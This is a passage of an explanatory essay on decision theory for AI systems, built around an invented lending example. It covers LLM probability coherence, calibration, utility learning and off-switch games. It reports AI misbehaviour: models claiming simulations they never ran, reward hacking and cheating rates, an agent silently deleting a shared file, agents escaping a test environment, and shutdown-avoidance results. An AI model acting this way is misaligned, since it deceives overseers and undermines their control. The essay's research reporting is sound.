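Andrews and Sarkar then varied the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B. Irrelevant remarks from the user raised incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. The largest increases came when the user reported an uninformed gut feeling that the probability was "around 70%" or said they felt optimistic, but even mentioning that they had drunk coffee that morning had an effect. Across five repeats, 95% of answers were identical, so random variation was not the main cause. Putting all 14 questions in one query removed nearly all the incoherence. These experiments cover one model and one kind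 of forecast, so the size of the effects may not carry over to lending.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found a similar contrast using questions about future events. For almost every combination of model and probability rule, more than half of the sets of answers allowed a Dutch book when related questions were asked in separate conversations. When the questions were asked in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

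Incoherent probabilities matter to a lender because they make decisions depend on how a question is worded. Suppose a model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 8%, but in another session estimates her chance of repayment at 88%, which implies a 12% risk. If the lender's cutoff falls between 8% and 12%, it should approve the loan on the first estimate and refuse it on the second. The lender can check for such inconsistencies before any loan has matured, because the check doesn't require outcomes.

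### Consistency over time

Coherence also restricts how probabilities change. In the missed-bill example, the probability rises from 5% to 13.6% for the 11% of applicants with a missed bill and falls to 3.9% for the other 89%. The average of the two new probabilities, weighted by group size, is the original 5%. If a program follows Bayes' rule, its current probability always equals the weighted average of the probabilities it could have after the next piece of evidence.

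Suppose instead that the program moves to 20% if the file shows a missed bill and still moves to 3.9% otherwise. The average is then about 5.7%, and a bettor who trades with the program before and after the file arrives can make a sure profit. That profit can reach about 0.7% of the program's starting wealth, according to a formula in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026).

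Reason and colleagues also measured this kind of incoherence in working prediction models. One version or another of TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data, made the best predictions on seven of eight datasets. Yet on all five datasets that involved sorting cases into classes, TabPFN was at least ten times as incoherent as a generally less accurate method. In a separate test of models that choose which data to collect next, incoherence often changed the choice, but how much a changed choice worsened the results depended on the model's accuracy, not its incoherence.

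Filbry and colleagues tested whether language models can apply Bayes' rule. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and gave the models every probability they needed, so that each problem had one correct answer. Without written reasoning, the models' answers drifted far from the correct one after a few experiments, but recent models came close when they reasoned in writing. A harder version had no exact formula and required simulation, and models without access to code sometimes reported the results of simulations they had never run. Once Gemini 2.5 Pro could execute code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the correct method. A lender who relies on a model for such calculations should therefore check that the code ran.

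Several other tests found models giving too much weight to the latest evidence. In *BayesBench* (2026), the larger of seven open-weight models could move their estimates too far towards the extremes after a run of coin flips. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models choosing experiments overreacted to new data rather than clinging to their priors. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that models sharply lowered the probability of a conviction when weak evidence followed strong evidence, although order should make no difference. Long interactions add to the problem. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), agreement between Bayes' rule and the beliefs that researchers read from inside the models fell by more than half within ten rounds of simple games. A lender can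 check whether a model overweights the latest evidence by giving it the same documents in a different order.

### Measuring calibration

Checking calibration requires outcomes. Suppose the lender runs a trial in which it approves 1,000 applicants regardless of what the program recommends. The program gives 600 of them a 5% risk of default, and 72 default. It gives the other 400 a 20% risk, and 80 default. The default rate in the first group is 12%, which is 7 percentage points above the prediction, and the rate in the second group matches the prediction. Weighted by group size, the average gap between predicted and actual rates is 4.2 percentage points. This figure, called the expected calibration error, is the most popular measure of calibration.

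In a small group, the default rate can differ from the predicted probability by chance. If the program had put only 25 people at 5% and three had defaulted, the rate would also be 12%, but even with perfect calibration, three or more people in such a group would default about 13% of the time. Outside a trial, the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't check the probabilities above its cut-off.

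The measure can also change sharply when the predictions barely change, which Gopalan and Hu illustrate with an extreme case. In lending terms, suppose half the applicants are certain to default, the rest are certain to repay, and the program gives everyone a 50% chance of default. The calibration error is zero. If the program then moves the defaulters to 50.1% and the others to 49.9%, its predictions are slightly better, but the error rises to almost 50 points because each stated probability now applies to a group in which everyone or no one defaults. Grouping predictions into bands doesn't reliably help, since the result can depend on whether the number of bands is odd or even.

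Researchers have designed smoother measures that don't jump like this. A change from 10.1% to 9.9% barely affects them, but it still turns the lending program's refusal into an approval. For this reason, *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) warns that a low error on such a measure doesn't make predictions safe to act on.

Good calibration overall can also hide poor calibration within a group. Suppose the program gives 400 people an 8% chance of default and 8% of them default, but the rate is 14% among the 100 who are self-employed and 6% among the rest. The lender loses an average of 400 on each self-employed borrower. Multicalibration, a stricter standard, requires calibration within each of a large collection of groups. Someone still has to choose the groups, and each needs enough data.

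### Rewarding honest probabilities

A scoring rule assigns a forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by reporting the probability they actually believe. Squared error, also called the Brier score, is proper. If a forecaster believes the risk is q and reports r, the expected penalty is:

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

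The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the best report is r = q. A forecaster who believes the risk is 12% expects a penalty of 0.1056 for reporting 12% and 0.1105 for reporting 5%.

Absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the outcome, isn't proper, though it seems just as reasonable. For a belief of 12%, the expected penalty for reporting r is 0.12(1 − r) + 0.88r, or 0.12 + 0.76r, which is lowest when r is 0. A program trained to minimise absolute error would learn to report zero risk for anyone with less than a 50% chance of defaulting, and the lender would approve them all.

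A proper score doesn't show why a forecaster scored badly, because poor forecasting and unpredictable borrowers both raise the penalty. Squared error also penalises reporting a 62% risk as 55% as much as reporting a 12% risk as 5%, although only the second mistake changes the lender's decision.

Describing a score to a language model does not give it the incentive that training on the score would. In tests on medical diagnosis, Yamin and colleagues told models that their answers would be scored by squared error. The probabilities that GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 stated changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the question. Llama 4 Scout's probabilities changed considerably more, which is a reason to distrust them.

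### What miscalibration costs

In the lender's trial, the program estimated a 5% risk of default for 600 people, but 12% of them defaulted. The lender expected to gain 300,000 on their loans, or 500 per loan, but it lost 120,000, or 200 per loan.

If the true rate had been 9%, lending would still have been right, so the error would not have led to any bad decisions. Gopalan and Hu describe a measure that captures this difference by comparing what a decision-maker gains by trusting the forecasts with what the best possible rule based on the same forecasts would gain. At a true rate of 12%, the best rule is to refuse everyone the program puts at 5%, so trusting the program costs 200 per loan, compared with nothing at 9%.

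This cost is zero in every decision problem if and only if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Otherwise, when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the cost is at most twice the expected calibration error. In the trial, the error is 0.042 and the lender's payoffs span 10,000, so the limit is 840 per application. The actual cost is only 120, because the 400 people at 20% were rightly marked for refusal.

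### Decision calibration

Full calibration requires outcomes to occur as often as predicted, at every stated probability. This is manageable when the only outcomes are repayment and default. But the data required can grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes, such as different amounts and dates of repayment.

Decision calibration is a weaker requirement. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) defines it option by option: the average forecast must match the average outcome across all the cases in which the forecasts favour that option. The lender therefore needs to check only two groups, applicants with a stated risk below 10% and those above 10%. In each group, the average stated risk must equal the default rate.

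Kiyani and colleagues prove that a cautious decision-maker can then act as if the forecasts were correct. If the lender knows only that the forecasts pass these checks, no other rule for turning forecasts into decisions has a better worst case, though another rule may do better in practice. Suppose half of the approved borrowers have a stated risk of 4% and a true risk of 12%, while the other half have a stated risk of 9% and a true risk of 1%. The stated and true risks both average 6.5%, so the forecasts pass, but the lender loses an average of 200 on each loan in the first half.

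The theorem assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility, that there are finitely many options, and that the checks hold for the people the program will assess. The checks also depend on the lender's utilities. If the lender starts to score a default at −19,000, its cut-off falls to 5%, and forecasts that passed the checks at 10% may now fail. One forecaster can serve several lenders if it passes the checks for each of them.

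For forecasts that fall short of this standard, Kiyani and colleagues derive a more cautious rule, which they tested on a staffing problem for a bike-hire scheme. Under normal conditions, the rule scored 0.463, slightly lower than the 0.474 for trusting the forecasts. When they shifted the outcomes in the way most harmful to someone who trusted the forecasts, the rule scored 0.412, compared with 0.393 for trusting them.

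### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of outcomes that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The lender takes past loans that weren't used to train the program and scores how surprising each loan's outcome was. The score could be 1 minus the probability the program assigned to that outcome. The lender then finds the level that about 90% of these scores don't exceed. For a new applicant, the set contains every outcome that would score no higher than that level. It might contain only "repay", or both "repay" and "default". The guarantee holds even if the program's probabilities are poor, although poor probabilities tend to produce larger and less useful sets.

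Sets best suit decision-makers who want a dependable minimum more than a good average. For them, *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that the best policy is to design the sets well and then choose the option whose worst outcome within the set is best. A lender following this policy approves a loan only if the set excludes default.

The guarantee relies on exchangeability, meaning that the new case is as likely as any past one to have any given score. A recession breaks this assumption, as does an advertising campaign that attracts a different kind of applicant. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) relies on a weighted version, in which some past cases count more than others. This helps only if the weights reflect how the new cases differ from the past ones.

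The guarantee also holds only on average. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, distinguishes coverage for each kind of case from coverage across all cases, which conformal prediction provides from data alone. Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants get the set "repay" and the other 500 get "repay or default". The larger set includes both outcomes and is never wrong, so all 100 errors that a 90% guarantee allows can fall among the 500 "repay" applicants, whom the lender approves. Their default rate would be 20%, and the lender would lose an average of 1,000 per loan.

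*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) addresses this weakness with a separate guarantee for each action. If 90% coverage holds among approved applicants, at most 10% of them default, and the hypothetical lender at least breaks even on average.

### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

When a language model supplies both the probability and the decision, the lender also has to check that the two are consistent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from one type of answer predicted the other type well.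 The answer to one direct question about the probability captured over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

They also told the models when to act, using three equivalent descriptions: a probability cut-off, the costs of the two possible mistakes, or a bet. One version set the cut-off at 10%, with one mistake nine times as costly as the other, as in the invented lending example. Of the three models whose cut-offs they compared in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra followed the instructions most closely. The weaker models' cut-offs shifted with the wording and were often higher when the instruction was described as a bet.

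A model that acts on its beliefs may still hold different beliefs in different sessions. With Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, about half of the variation in the probabilities stated for a single case came from which line of reasoning the model happened to write first. An auditor who asks for a probability later in a new session may therefore get a different figure from the one used for the decision.

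In tests on medical diagnosis, Yamin and colleagues found a gap between models' stated probabilities and their decisions for every combination of model and dataset. Using the model's decision along with its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5 or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. A model that passed the test could still be misreporting its beliefs on purpose, since the test only shows whether its statements and actions are compatible.

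A model's statements can also match its actions without being true. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question, rated their confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. Their stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. In the four models tested without reasoning, the probabilities they internally assigned to the answer options separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. A review by Steyvers and Peters, summarised in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), likewise found stated confidence less reliable than internal probabilities and more likely to be too high.

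A lender can correct stated probabilities by comparing them with past outcomes, for example by reading the model's 5% as 12%. But in the medical tests, a gap between probabilities and decisions remained after this kind of correction. The lender should therefore apply its own formula to the corrected 12%, because the model may still recommend lending.

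## Choosing the objective and allowing for mistakes in it

The invented lender's cut-off rises from 0.10 to 0.25 if it counts the harm to each good borrower it refuses as a loss of 2,000. Counting even a much smaller loss can change who gets a loan.

Suppose the lender counts a harm of only 300 each time it refuses someone who would have repaid. If p is again the probability of default, then:

EU(refuse) = (1 − p) × (−300) = −300 + 300p

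Lending is still worth 1,000 − 10,000p, so the program should lend when 10,300p is less than 1,300. This raises the cut-off from 0.10 to about 0.126. For an applicant with a 12% risk of default, lending is worth −200 and refusing −264, so the program now approves her loan although nothing about her has changed.

Any harm above about 227 would have this effect, so two directors who put the harm at 300 and 3,000 can still agree to lend to her. But a default also hurts the borrower, who may lose her savings and her credit record. If the lender counts that as a harm of 1,000, the cut-off drops to about 0.115 and the program refuses her again. Someone at the lender has to choose both figures and defend them.

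### Getting utilities from people

One way to set a utility is to interview people using the gambles in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. An interviewer could ask a director to compare turning away a good borrower with a gamble that ends in either repayment or default, and vary the chance of default until she finds the two equally bad. If she settles on 13%, the gamble is worth −300, so she is treating the refusal as a harm of 300. An answer of 10% would imply no harm, and 15% would imply a harm of 500.

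A shift of three percentage points in her answer can therefore decide whether the applicant at 12% gets a loan, and people are bad at this kind of judgement. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, lists framing effects, anchoring and misjudged high and low probabilities among the ways human choices systematically depart from the theory. A careful interviewer would repeat the question in terms of an 87% chance of repayment and see whether the answer stays the same.

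The other way is to infer utilities from what people choose. AI researchers usually assume that people choose better options more often but not always, according to this formula:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × EU(c))

P(c) is the probability that the person chooses option c, ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random. A hypothetical loan officer with a β of 0.004 and the lender's original values would approve 88% of applicants with a 5% risk and 31% of those with a 12% risk. A learning program uses her approvals to find the utilities that make them most likely.

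Developers of language models do much the same on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people repeatedly choose the better of two answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

However, the same choices can fit more than one objective. If the officer approves half of the applicants at a 12.6% risk, she may be counting a harm of 300 to good borrowers, or she may think that a default costs the lender about 6,900 rather than 9,000. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a more worrying result by Armstrong and Mindermann. Even a rule that favours simpler explanations can't exclude the absurd hypothesis that a person is trying to get as little of what she wants as possible. Whoever builds the learning program has to supply assumptions about how people make mistakes, and has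 to defend those assumptions too.

### When the score comes apart from the aim

What matters is often hard to measure, so an organisation scores its system on something easier. Suppose the invented lender makes five-year loans but judges the program by first-year defaults. One type of loan has a default rate of 3% in the first year and 15% over the full term. The first-year rate gives an expected gain of 700 per loan, but the lender loses an average of 500 per loan over the full term.

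Better forecasting could correct that error. The problem becomes harder if the program can also set the terms of the loan. It could then improve its score by moving most repayments to the second year, which would cut first-year defaults without making anyone more likely to repay or helping the lender.

AI researchers call this reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case from tests by the security company Gray Swan, in which an AI agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

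Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker with others that the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) took from the same test.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
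| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Differences this large make the choice of model important to anyone deploying an agent. But the rates may not carry over to other work, and even a low rate can mean many incidents. If the 0.8% rate applied to lending, a program handling 10,000 applications would cheat on 80 of them.

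In an earlier experiment described by the US standards agency NIST, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made benchmark tasks impossible to complete honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. But in Gray Swan's test, some of the strongest models cheated least. The two findings are compatible because cheating is the only way to pass an impossible task, and more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat.

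This section uses "cheating" as the UK's AI Security Institute does, to mean shortcuts that are out of scope or against the rules, without necessarily implying an intention to deceive. Such shortcuts can have serious consequences with or without that intention. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

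It is hard to count how often agents exploit loopholes because human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. Efroni plants loopholes in coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. A lender could similarly leave the record of whether the loan was repaid in a few test files, then check whether the program's decisions depend on it. This method only detects the use of loopholes that someone thought to plant.

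### A machine that is unsure of its objective

Lenders can fix the flaws they notice in an objective. To address the ones they miss, some researchers propose a machine that treats its objective as uncertain. They model this as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share one utility function but only the person knows it. The machine starts with probabilities over what she might want and updates them as it observes what she does.

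In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse a very small game of this kind, in which a machine is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing human oversight; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose, in another invented case, that the machine gives the action a probability of 0.6 of being worth +10 to her and 0.4 of being worth −10. If she never makes a mistake, its options have these values:

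- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting has an expected utility 4 higher than acting, because 40% of the time she prevents a loss of 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Her decision gives the machine information about what she wants, and when waiting itself does no harm, having that information can't lower expected utility.

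Now let e be the probability that she makes the wrong decision, whichever that is. Waiting is then worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4. At an error rate of 0.5, her decision is no better than a coin toss, and waiting is worth 1. Similarly, the machine has no reason to let lightning trip its off switch, because a lightning strike carries no information about whether the action was good.

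### Why a certain machine gains nothing

The limit of 0.4 equals the probability that the action is bad. In general, if the action is worth +10 with probability q and −10 otherwise, waiting is better than acting only when e is below 1 − q. A machine that assigns a 99% probability to the action being good should wait only for someone who makes the wrong decision less than 1% of the time.

If the machine is certain that the action is good, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10 × (1 − e). If it is certain that the action is bad, switching itself off is worth 0 and waiting is worth −10e. In both cases, waiting is at best as good as the alternative, and any chance of human error (e > 0) makes it worse. The machine makes the same calculation when its certainty is mistaken, which is when the person most needs the switch to work.

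*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a related result about agents that simply maximise expected reward. In its setting, shutdown earns 0 forever, while some states that people regard as catastrophic earn a positive reward. The agent can also rewrite its own reward to a constant more than twice the normal maximum. It therefore prefers to avoid shutdown and to rewrite its reward.

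A machine should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. There is little doubt about what the car should do, and the toddler's use of the switch would be weak evidence that the car was driving badly. They show that when the machine's uncertainty about an action's value follows a bell curve, the gain from waiting for the person's decision is one quantity minus another. The first is the variance of the curve multiplied by how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's value. The second is the size of the action's expected value multiplied by the chance that the person overrules the machine. For the car, the first quantity is close to zero.

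In the lending example, the program might not have been told whether the lender counts the harm of 300. For the applicant at 12%, lending is worse than refusing by 200 if the harm doesn't count and better by 64 if it does. If the two possibilities are equally likely, lending loses an average of 68 compared with refusing, so the program should refuse if it doesn't ask. If it asks the directors and they answer correctly, it can lend only when the harm counts, for an average gain of 32. Asking is worthwhile if it costs less than 32, and the same answer will apply to every similar applicant.

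Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that building extra uncertainty into a machine for safety makes it more likely to defer to a person but less useful. The machine was most valuable to the person when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and additional deference reduced that value more when the machine had more options. A lending program with extreme uncertainty would refer every file to an officer, so the lender would be paying for both the program and the officer.

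### Objections from faulty beliefs and missing information

The theorem assumes that the machine gives some probability to the true value of its action. In the worked case, a programming error that recorded −10 as +10 would make the action look good whatever the person wanted. The machine would then be wrongly certain that it should act, and would calculate no benefit from waiting.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) develops this objection. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original form of the assistance game. In the paper's example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. The machine's reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes it assign +54 to the outcome worth −50. A faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person orders. In 5% of cases the result is −50, which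 lowers the expected total by 2.5. Since the person can never gain more than 2, no strategy gives her a positive expected result. Giving her a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no reason to obey it.

Hard-coding obedience to the button helps. The person can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it starts on the risky one, which gives an expected value of 0.9. But a faulty machine will bypass the point where the button works if it finds a way to. A large reward for shutting down makes even a sound machine shut down. Carey also tries a reward equal to what the machine would otherwise have expected to receive. The machine then obeys if avoiding the button would bring it a slight loss, and disobeys if it would bring a slight gain.

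Carey concludes that people need a small shutdown module whose code is simple enough to verify and which works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong. He objects to relying on uncertainty alone, but thinks such a design could fit within the assistance framework. The lender could have a separate routine that stops all payments on command, regardless of the program's objective.

Another difficulty arises when the machine and the person know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has some code for deleting files. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only whether the code was written for 1.0 or 2.0. The four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

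| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The two do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. That policy is worth 1.75 and is the best available, even though the person is perfectly rational and both want the same result.

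If the assistant could tell her which kind of code it had, she could make every decision correctly, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer when the person knows everything it knows. When she knows less than that, giving her more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, can make it optimal for the machine to defer to her less often. So a lender that gives its officers one more column of data can't assume that the program should refer more cases to them.

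In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt set out conditions sufficient for an assistance-game agent to shut down when it should. The agent must know what the person has observed and have full control over whether it shuts down, and the person must never ask for an unnecessary shutdown. These conditions are hard to meet in a system that people want to switch off because something has gone wrong.

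The machine also defers less as it learns. Each answer from the person reduces its uncertainty, and so reduces what it gains by waiting for her. Little is lost if the machine has learned correctly, because it now does what she would have chosen, but it may become confident on bad evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the person is the machine's only source of information in their game. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

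### Uncertainty, incomparable options and strict priorities

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, reworks the off-switch game so that the machine learns utilities from a person's stated preferences. An earlier reworking, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), did not include this learning. Benavoli and colleagues also criticise it for treating an irrational person as someone who picks the worst option. In their version, the person sometimes confuses options of similar value. They prove that with such a person, deferring is never the best choice for a machine without uncertainty. If the machine is uncertain, deferring is best in some cases but not all.

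Benavoli and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew a utility function at random, generated 30 noisy comparisons from it, and gave these to four versions of the machine. One version kept only its best estimate, as a standard neural network does, and never deferred. The other three tracked their uncertainty in different ways and made broadly similar decisions. The researchers conclude that even an approximate measure of uncertainty is better than none. Since all four versions followed the theory by design, the simulations don't show how often a deployed system would defer.

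Their second result concerns people who can't rank some options. Suppose a director cares about profit and about access to credit, and compares two policies. The first scores 10 for profit and 2 for access, and the second 4 and 7. If she has to pick one, she may give profit half the weight one day and choose the first policy, by 6 to 5.5. The next day she may give it 40% and choose the second, by 5.8 to 5.2. Neither choice is a mistake, but a machine that assumes she has a single utility function will treat the reversal as an error. If the machine is also certain of its estimate, it will conclude that it shouldn't defer to her.

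The proposed remedy lets people answer that they can't compare two options, and has the machine learn several utility functions at once. If the person is rational, deferring to them is then never worse than the alternatives. But when no option is better by every measure, the theory doesn't determine which to choose.

The third result is about shutdown commands. Thornley had shown that a machine discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed, and will act on it. No finite bonus for obeying can outweigh every possible list of tasks. A bonus of 100, for example, outweighs one task worth 10 but not eleven such tasks. Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose a strict ranking, which gives up the continuity axiom. The machine first compares options by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction, and considers the value of its tasks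 only to break ties.

Strict rankings are risky for vaguer rules. A machine that put "do not kill" above everything could never drive a car, since every journey carries some risk of killing someone. A shutdown instruction is clearer, provided people have prepared for what follows, as airlines do by having a pilot ready when the autopilot switches off. Benavoli and colleagues leave how to build such a ranking into a real system to future work. Until someone works that out, Carey's objection still applies, because a programming error could affect the ranking as easily as the utilities. Benavoli and colleagues also leave open how to handle the different beliefs in Garber's game.

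### Are preferences the right target?

Assistance games still treat a person's preferences as the objective. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this is a mistake because people construct their preferences from reasons and values. A director may prefer to approve more first-time buyers because she believes that home ownership makes families secure. If she learned that many of these buyers end up in serious debt, she might change her mind. A utility function can record her preference without the reason for it, and a machine given only that function can't predict when she would stop holding the preference.

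Preferences also change, and a machine can change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that checking whether a system satisfies people's expressed preferences can't show whether it respected those preferences or shaped them. A lending app that persuaded customers to want larger loans and then granted them would score well by that measure. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current training methods treat preferences as fixed and shared by everyone.

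Even stable preferences may be bad. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) claims that coherent and locally legitimate human preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction, so it also rejects the pluralist proposal to align AI with the full range of people's values.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that each AI system follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. For a lending program, these might be the standards of a responsible loan officer. The program would then have a reason not to exploit an applicant's eagerness to borrow, even if she and the lender both preferred the loan.

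Defenders of preferences accept part of this criticism. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that Russell, who favours the approach, lists antisocial preferences, changing preferences and the difficulty of inferring preferences among its problems. Benavoli and colleagues reply to several objections with a more flexible model of preferences, which drops the assumption of a single precise utility function, allows for human error, and uses the data to determine whether a person's choices satisfy independence. They answer the worry that people may lie to the machine by arguing that a person has nothing to gain by misleading a machine that maximises her utility. They don't try to settle the moral question, and say they don't fully endorse the utilitarian view behind assistance games.

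Greater flexibility makes it easier to describe someone's preferences, but it doesn't show that a machine should act on them. Role-based standards, though, rarely settle cases near the cut-off. "Lend responsibly" doesn't determine whether to approve the applicant at 12%, and any consistent cut-off implies some exchange rate between wrongful refusals and defaults. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for this by accepting learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other, and lending may be such a task. The lender would still need a figure like 300, but it would have to come from a standard that borrowers could also accept, not just from a survey of the directors' preferences.

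## Deciding under limits of time, data and computation

A lender with good probabilities and an agreed objective still has to work out which option is best, and that can take more calculation than any machine can do.

In the invented lending example, the program has two options for a single file and can compare them in a fraction of a second. Suppose that 100 people apply on the same day, that several of them work for the same employer, and that the lender will go bankrupt if too many loans fail together. The program can no longer judge the files one at a time, because the risk of each loan depends on which others it makes. There are 2<sup>100</sup> possible sets of loans, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. A machine that checked a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. Mathematical shortcuts can rule out most of the sets in many problems like this one, but they are not guaranteed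 to do so.

The classical theory requires knowledge as well as calculation. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, pointed out that a person would have to know what each option could lead to, how likely each result is, and how every result ranks against every other. He saw no evidence that people can do this in choices of any complexity. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) described two officials who ran Milwaukee's playgrounds in the 1930s. They agreed on their aims but kept arguing over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. The standard economic method was to move money from one to the other until an extra dollar did equal good in both. They couldn't use it because nobody could measure how much good a dollar did in either.

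The world also keeps changing while a machine calculates. Russell and Subramanian note that a chess program searching every line to the end of the game would choose excellent moves but lose because it ran out of time.

### Stopping at good enough

Simon's alternative was to search until an option meets a preset standard, the aspiration level, and then take it. He called this satisficing. In his 1955 example, someone selling a house will accept any offer above 15,000 dollars. An offer of 25,000 would be better than one of 16,000, but the seller may have to accept or reject each offer before seeing the next.

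The aspiration level matters a great deal. Suppose every offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10,000 and 20,000 dollars, and waiting for each one costs 200 dollars.

| Lowest price accepted | Average number of offers | Average sale price | Left after waiting costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 2 | 17,500 | 17,100 |
| 18,000 | 5 | 19,000 | 18,000 |
| 19,900 | 100 | 19,950 | −50 |

The best minimum price is 18,000, because at that price the average gain from waiting for one more offer equals its cost, 200. A seller who guesses 15,000 instead earns only 900 less on average after costs, but one who holds out for nearly the highest possible price spends the whole proceeds on waiting for offers.

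Calculating the best aspiration level requires knowing the range of offers in advance, and Simon thought most real decisions were too complex for that. He proposed levels that adjust instead, rising when good options are easy to find and falling when they aren't. He suggested that this might lead to the same choices as the full calculation in the long run.

A decision-maker can also simplify the problem and then solve it exactly. The lender could ignore the shared employers and judge each file by the 10% cut-off, which is the optimal policy if defaults are unrelated and only average profit matters. Alternatively, it could keep the shared employers in the model and accept the first set of loans that earns enough with a low enough chance of bankruptcy. Simon held that neither approach is better in general. The first policy is optimal only for the simplified model, although calling it optimal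 makes it sound more rigorous. If a large local employer closes, the loans chosen under that policy could bankrupt the lender.

Satisficing can greatly reduce the work of making a decision. Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game could go about 10<sup>24</sup> ways. By looking only for moves that led to a clearly won position, he cut the search to fewer than 100 lines of play in each of the two positions he tried.

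### The value of computation

Metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason, treats each further calculation as an option with its own expected utility. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, a 2026 paper comparing people with language models, gives a simple version of the formula. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) defines the value of one more unit of thinking as:

E[V(s′) − V(s)] − κ

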